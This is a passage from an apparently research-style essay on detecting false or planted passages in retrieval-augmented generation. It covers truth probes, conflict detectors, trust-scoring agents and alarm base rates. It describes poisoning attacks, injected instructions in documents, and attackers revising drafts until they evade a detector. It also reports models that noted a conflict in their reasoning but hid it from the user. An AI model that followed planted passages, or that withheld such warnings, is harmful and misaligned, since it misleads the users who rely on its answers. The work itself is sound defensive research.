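A probe that read whether the model represents its answer as true would avoid many of these difficulties. Researchers have found directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones, and the hope is that "Julian Castro" would still fall on the false side after a passage had led the model to say it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) requires such a direction to depend only on a sentence's meaning, not its form. It therefore tests probes on prompts that include wrong worked examples. A false passage is a harder problem because it gives the model apparent evidence that the wrong answer is true.

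*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a premise earlier in the prompt changes such a probe's estimate of whether a statement is true. In one example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" comes before the statement "The children are wet." The paper tested four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

A model could take a premise as given, or it could discount a premise that it represents as false. Only discounting would help with false passages, because a model that takes every passage as given will also represent the wrong answer it draws from a false one as true.

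Schouten and colleagues found that the probes generally responded to the premises, but that irrelevant text often changed their estimates too. Suppose a relevant premise raises a probe's estimate from 0.5 to 0.9 and an unrelated one raises it to 0.6. The unrelated premise has a quarter of the effect of the relevant one, when it should have none. The researchers also shifted the model's representation of a premise along the truth direction, and their results suggest that this changed where the statement fell along the same direction. Truth directions therefore seem to be part of how a passage influences the model, so they cannot serve as an independent check on that influence.

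*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes trained with different prompts and reports that asking the model to judge truth changed the learned direction. Control prompts of the same length also changed it, though less. Truth directions emerged under every prompt, but a probe trained with one prompt may work poorly with another.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to general yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, the probes' output reversed too. To find a more stable direction, they added opposite-day prompts to the probes' training data.

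They then replayed a conversation in which a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The new probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic it rated the non-factual answers as more factual. The model's own answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. In a staged argument over whether language models are conscious, the probe's output swung back and forth as the model took each side.

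A false passage is always about the topic of the question, so these results suggest that a truth probe would fail where it is most needed. One result is more hopeful, because the representations barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. Lampinen and colleagues did not test retrieved passages, which resemble the story in that the model did not assert them, but resemble the conversations in that nothing marks them as fiction. The changes were larger in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the 12-billion one and almost absent in the 4-billion one, which is a reason to doubt that larger models will have steadier truth directions.

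### Lost, or only reversed

A model may still be tracking the truth when a probe's output reverses. When a model answers honestly, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained only on honest answers could be detecting either one. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) describes a similar reversal in a model instructed to lie and leaves open whether the reversed signal represents truth, intent or something less interpretable.

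*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this objection in detail. Suppose a probe reads the answer the model is about to give, and the model lies on every question. The probe's AUROC for truth will be close to 0, so reversing its scores would give a nearly perfect detector, even though the low AUROC looks like a complete loss of the truth. The paper therefore recommends training truth probes on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts. Lampinen and colleagues took a step in that direction with their opposite-day prompts, but the chakra conversation still reversed their probe. For false passages, the equivalent would be to train on a mixture of right and misled answers.

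The two papers also differ on where in the network the reversal happens. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained on honest contexts still read the true answer in the middle layers and reversed only later. This fits the evidence from Zhao and colleagues that the conflict signal peaks before the model settles on a source. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, the reversal was already present at the first layers where the probe worked, about a third of the way through the model. A model told to lie may need to work out the true answer before reversing it, whereas a model playing a role may not. It is an open question whether a misled model is more like the one told to lie or the one playing a role, and the answer determines whether a detector that probes the middle layers could help.

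*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that several earlier datasets used different system prompts for honest and dishonest answers, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. To rule this out, the paper tests whether a probe can tell a truthful answer from a false one when both follow the same system prompt, which asks for false answers.

The same control would work for false passages. Researchers could keep one false passage in the prompt, insert the right answer as the model's reply, then replace it with the false one, and compare the probe's scores. A probe that detected only edited or planted text would score both replies about the same, while one that had access to the model's memory would score them differently. None of the studies of conflict probes, attention collapse or forecasting described above reports this test.

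## Telling a false passage from a welcome correction

Even if a probe, or a second run without the passage, reliably detects that a passage contradicts the model's memory, the system still has to determine which one is correct. Qwen2.5-7B answers from memory that Joe Biden is president of the United States. A perfect conflict detector would flag a passage naming Donald Trump, who won the 2024 election, just as it would flag one naming the invented Oliver Trump.

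Developers supply passages largely because a model's memory is incomplete and goes out of date. Many passages that conflict with that memory are therefore corrections that the model should accept.

### How many alarms concern false passages

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each based on one passage. Twenty of the passages are false, and all 20 contradict the model's memory. Of the 980 true passages, 147 (15%) also contradict its memory. A detector catches 90% of these conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the answers without a conflict.

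| Passage | Answers | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False, contradicts memory | 20 | 18 |
| True, contradicts memory | 147 | 132 |
| True, does not contradict memory | 833 | 42 |
| Total | 1,000 | 192 |

Only 18 of the 192 alarms, or 9%, concern false passages. Even a perfect detector would raise that share only to 12%, because 147 of its 167 alarms would still concern corrections.

The share depends far more on how common false passages are. The next table keeps the other rates the same.

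| Share of passages that are false | Alarms that concern false passages | With a perfect conflict detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 9% | 12% |
| 10% | 36% | 43% |
| 20% | 56% | 63% |
| 50% | 84% | 87% |

Many experiments resemble the bottom row. Huang and colleagues, for example, paired every question with one true and one false passage. The same detector would look much worse in a product where false passages are rare, and it would do worse on subjects the model knows poorly. If 2% of passages were false and 40% of true passages contradicted the model's memory, only 5% of the alarms from a perfect detector of contradictions would be for false passages.

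*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of why real sources disagree. Expert annotators read the Google results for 458 queries, about nine per query. They found no conflict in 161 queries, different but compatible answers in 115, and contested opinions or research in 115. Out-of-date pages accounted for the conflict in 62 queries, and false or inaccurate pages in only five. In one of those five, a page gave the release date of a television season as 30 May 2017, the day the season ended.

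Cattan and colleagues chose queries likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions do not describe ordinary searches. They also describe conflicts between pages rather than between a page and a model's memory. Still, a model's memory can be out of date, as an old page can, and out-of-date pages caused 12 times as many conflicts as false ones.

### What could decide between passage and memory

*Don't Pick a Winner* puts the problem in terms of odds. When passage and memory disagree,

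odds that the passage is right = prior odds × strength of the evidence

where the prior odds reflect how often each source is right in such conflicts, and the evidence counts only if it is more likely when one source is right than when the other is. In the example, the prior odds favour the passage by 147 to 20, or 7.35 to 1, even if memory is right in all 20 cases.

The size of the conflict between a passage and the model's own answer may not help tell a false passage from a correction. A common measure of this conflict is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the model's answer probabilities with and without the passage and treats the two symmetrically. If the model gives Biden a probability of 0.9 and another name 0.1 without the passage, and the passage reverses those figures, the divergence is 0.37 nats whether or not the passage is true.

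*Don't Pick a Winner* tests this with GRACE, a benchmark that pairs each question with right facts in one prompt and wrong facts in another. For Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence was higher with the wrong facts on 68% of 300 questions, so it gave some indication that the facts were false. But among prompts with wrong facts, the divergence averaged 0.375 when the model's answer from memory was right and 0.367 when it was wrong. A large divergence therefore didn't indicate that memory was the better source. A more direct test would compare facts that mislead the model with facts that correct it.

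Evidence for the model's remembered answer has to be strong to overcome the prior odds, which favour the passage. Suppose a model repeats the same answer from memory in every run four times as often when that answer is right as when it is wrong. That consistency would cut the odds in favour of the passage from 7.35 to 1.84, so the passage would still be more likely to be right. The percentile rule in ClashEval also helps only if the document is wrong in more than a quarter of conflicts, and here it is wrong in 12%.

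A model's judgment of a passage can be strong evidence when its memory is good. Huang and colleagues tested a rule in which GPT-4o judged whether the passage was correct and used its own answer if it decided the passage wasn't. On PopQA, where GPT-4o answered 81.0% of questions correctly from memory, the rule raised its accuracy with false passages from 12.3% to 73.3% and barely lowered its accuracy with true passages, from 97.3% to 96.7%. So it must have accepted at least four in five of the corrections it needed while rejecting most false passages. On ClashEval, where it answered only 39.0% correctly from memory, the same rule slightly lowered its accuracy with false passages, from 24.7% to 23.0%.

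The system in *Don't Pick a Winner* combines evidence about the model's memory with an estimate, supplied by the operator, of how often passages are right. The model lists relevant facts it knows in six separate runs, and a small trained network estimates how reliable each fact is, partly from how often it recurs. Another classifier gives each candidate answer a probability. For answers taken from the passage, the system then adjusts that probability:

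logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

Here logit P is ln[P/(1 − P)], π is the operator's estimate of the share of passages that are right, and π₀ is that share in the training data, which was 25%. An answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.95 if the operator expects 90% of passages to be right. The system answers if its best candidate has a probability above 0.5, and otherwise abstains.

Scores were the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When half of the contexts were right and the operator's estimate matched that share, the system beat the best alternative by 21.3 points with Qwen3.5-35B and 4.4 with Llama-3.1-8B. This advantage disappeared as the share of right contexts approached 100%. The classifier's probabilities also transferred poorly to new material. On ClashEval, it gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time.

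### When the model has no relevant memory

Comparing a passage with the model's memory cannot help when the model knows nothing about the question, as often happens with private documents, recent events and obscure facts. If the model guesses when it has no passage, almost every passage, true or false, will contradict its guess. If it declines to answer, there is no answer to compare with the passage. In a test on housing law, where the model got 60% of questions wrong without a passage, the Qwen version of the system in *Don't Pick a Winner* scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for simply reading the passage.

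The remaining evidence is the passages themselves, their sources, and whether they agree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models use such information. They gave each model two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, and measured how naming a source for each table changed the answer probabilities. Eleven models preferred both governments and newspapers to either private individuals or social media users.

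Repetition overrode that preference. When the prompt contained a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all 13 models favoured the repeated claim, although the repetition added no support. The average shift was 30 percentage points. Two tables from different users produced a shift of 34 points, but a single table naming both users produced only 6. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of sources. But Synthetic Web found that a single false article at the top of the results outweighed several true ones for GPT-5, so agreement among sources does not reliably protect a model either.

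The models also seldom abstained when they had no basis for choosing. When given two equally plausible tables and no named sources, seven of the 13 models gave the option "Can't be answered" an average probability below 3%. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% in Gemma-3-4B by training it to answer the same way with and without the repeated table and prompting it to consider credibility. They did not test models that reason before answering.

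A newer model can often detect that one of several otherwise agreeing sources is false. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took 96 queries with agreeing search results from Cattan and colleagues' collection, and changed one result for each query to support a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets as containing misinformation, compared with 3.1% of the originals. It detected some kind of conflict in 71.9% of the altered sets, so in about a fifth of them it detected the conflict but attributed it to another cause.

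If 2% of searches returned one false page, these rates would give about 41 alarms per 1,000 searches, roughly ten of them correct. That is about 25%, much better than the 9% in the memory example, though the detector misses nearly half of the false pages. The estimate is rough because the false-alarm rate comes from only three queries, none of which had real conflicts. Results containing outdated or contested information could cause more false alarms.

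A passage's source can help identify it as false even when its text doesn't. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a reliability score for each type of source to the search ranking. In a test with 120 health documents, this reduced the retrieval of planted low-credibility text. But the test depended on source labels identifying such text, so the method offers no protection against an error in a clinical guideline or a false page on a trusted site.

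### Checks made outside the model

Many systems use a separate program to check whether the retrieved passages support an answer. An answer based on a false passage passes this check because the passage does support it, as with the support checker in He's LightRAG experiment.

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tried to fill this gap with an "evaluation agent" that also looks for signs of tampering. It calculates a trust score,

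T = 0.40F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

where F measures how well the documents support the answer, C how well they agree with one another, and P how likely they are to have been tampered with. P draws on five signals, including suspicious phrases, odd formatting and contradictions within a document. Above a P of 0.70, the agent cuts the score further, by up to 40%. It flags any answer that scores below 0.5.

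Giri and colleagues tested the agent on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.3 70B. Each run had 85 clean samples and 15 with altered documents.

| Alteration | Altered samples flagged | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction to the model | 15 of 15 | 1 of 85 |
| Added contradicting statement | 8 of 15 | 1 of 85 |
| Subtle false qualification | 3 of 15 | 0 of 85 |
| Swapped name or number | 0 of 15 | 0 of 85 |
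| Mixture of the above | 6 of 15 | 0 of 85 |

The agent worked best on documents containing commands, which are easy to recognise by their wording. A plain false passage is more like a swapped name, and the agent missed every swapped name. The support score alone caught none of the 15 samples in the mixed run.

The formula can give a misled answer a higher trust score than a correct one. Documents with swapped names had an average P of about 0.32. If the model repeats the false name and the other documents don't address it, F and C might both be 0.9, which gives a trust score of 0.85. If the model instead gives the right answer from memory, no document supports it, so F takes its default value of 0.5 and the score falls to 0.69.

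The samples are small, so 0 out of 15 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 20%. Giri and colleagues also counted an altered document as missed if the search never retrieved it, which makes the agent look somewhat worse than it is. But other tests were no more encouraging. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, the agent was 73% accurate, while trusting every answer would have been 85% accurate. In a collection of secure-coding rules, it caught 58% of swaps, but 71% of its alarms were false.

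The mixed run produced no false alarms in 85 cases, but they could still be common in use, because that result is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. At that rate, if 2% of passages were false, the agent would raise about 39 false alarms and eight correct ones per 1,000 answers.

The model's confidence and the agent's trust score both depend heavily on the text that may be false. Giri and colleagues suggest adding an independent source of facts, such as Wikidata. Bronder's experiment supports this, since Claude Opus 5 never gave the planted code when it had a reliable source to check against. But the source has to cover the question, and if it does, the system could often answer from it directly.

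### Text written to avoid detection

These detection rates mostly come from tests against attackers who were not trying to avoid the detector. Once a detector is public, an attacker can test drafts against it and keep one that passes. If the detector caught 90% of drafts, independently of one another, an attacker who tried 22 drafts would have a 90% chance of getting at least one through. Detectors that rely on wording are especially easy to evade, because an attacker can change the wording without changing the false claim.

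Comparing the model's answers with and without the passage is harder to evade, because the attacker's wording can't affect the answer the model gives from memory. The attacker can still choose questions the model can't answer, or write a passage persuasive enough to look like a correction. The comparison would then detect the conflict, but the system might still accept the attacker's answer.

Persuasive text makes a large difference even when its author does not know which system will read it. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) added one false passage per question to a large Wikipedia collection and compared several systems built on GPT-5-mini. For each system, the table covers the questions it answered correctly without the false passage and for which its search retrieved that passage.

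| System | Misled by a plain false passage | Misled by one written to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Single search | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Program that examines about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

### Choosing a response to an alarm

Given Korn's results, searching again is a good first response when other sources are likely to exist. If it reduced errors by the same proportion as Korn's agent did compared with a single search, 192 further searches in the example of 1,000 answers would prevent about 13 of the 18 flagged errors, or about eight if the false passages were written to persuade. This estimate is rough because Korn's agent chose when to search and did not wait for an alarm. More elaborate processing does not always help. A system in which ten copies of the model debated the passages failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions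 even without a false passage, though Korn's version differed from the original design.

Abstaining avoids all 18 flagged errors but also withholds 174 answers that rest on true passages. If those answers are right, abstaining is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than about ten times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true of a drug dose but is unlikely for a sports record. Abstaining is much easier to justify when false passages are as common as true ones.

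A note to the user takes almost no effort to produce, and it leaves the correction available. It is most useful when the user can check the claim. Developers cannot assume that models will write such notes unprompted. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five recent models false documents on questions the models could answer correctly without them. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it substantially more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user, so some warnings never reached the user.

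The note should also reflect the reason for the conflict. Cattan and colleagues recommend preferring recent information when a source is out of date, presenting the different views on a contested question, and ignoring a source that is simply wrong. Khatri and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to 87.9% of queries when it wasn't told the type of conflict, and to 95.3% when it was given the correct type. Classifying the conflict with Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $3.65 per 1,000 queries and took about two seconds per query. Eight of 11 cheaper classifiers gave statistically similar accuracy at 25% to 37% of the cost when only the quarter of queries they were least certain about went to Gemini.

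Human review makes sense when an error could do serious harm and someone with access to better evidence can settle the conflict. Luo and colleagues argue that models should also become more cautious as the stakes rise, for example when drafting an official leaflet instead of a personal blog post, but none of their five models did so consistently. Reviewing all 192 alarms at five minutes each would take 16 hours, or 53 minutes for each false passage found. A detector with the rates that Khatri and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash would need about 20 minutes of review per false passage found, but would miss nearly half of the false passages.
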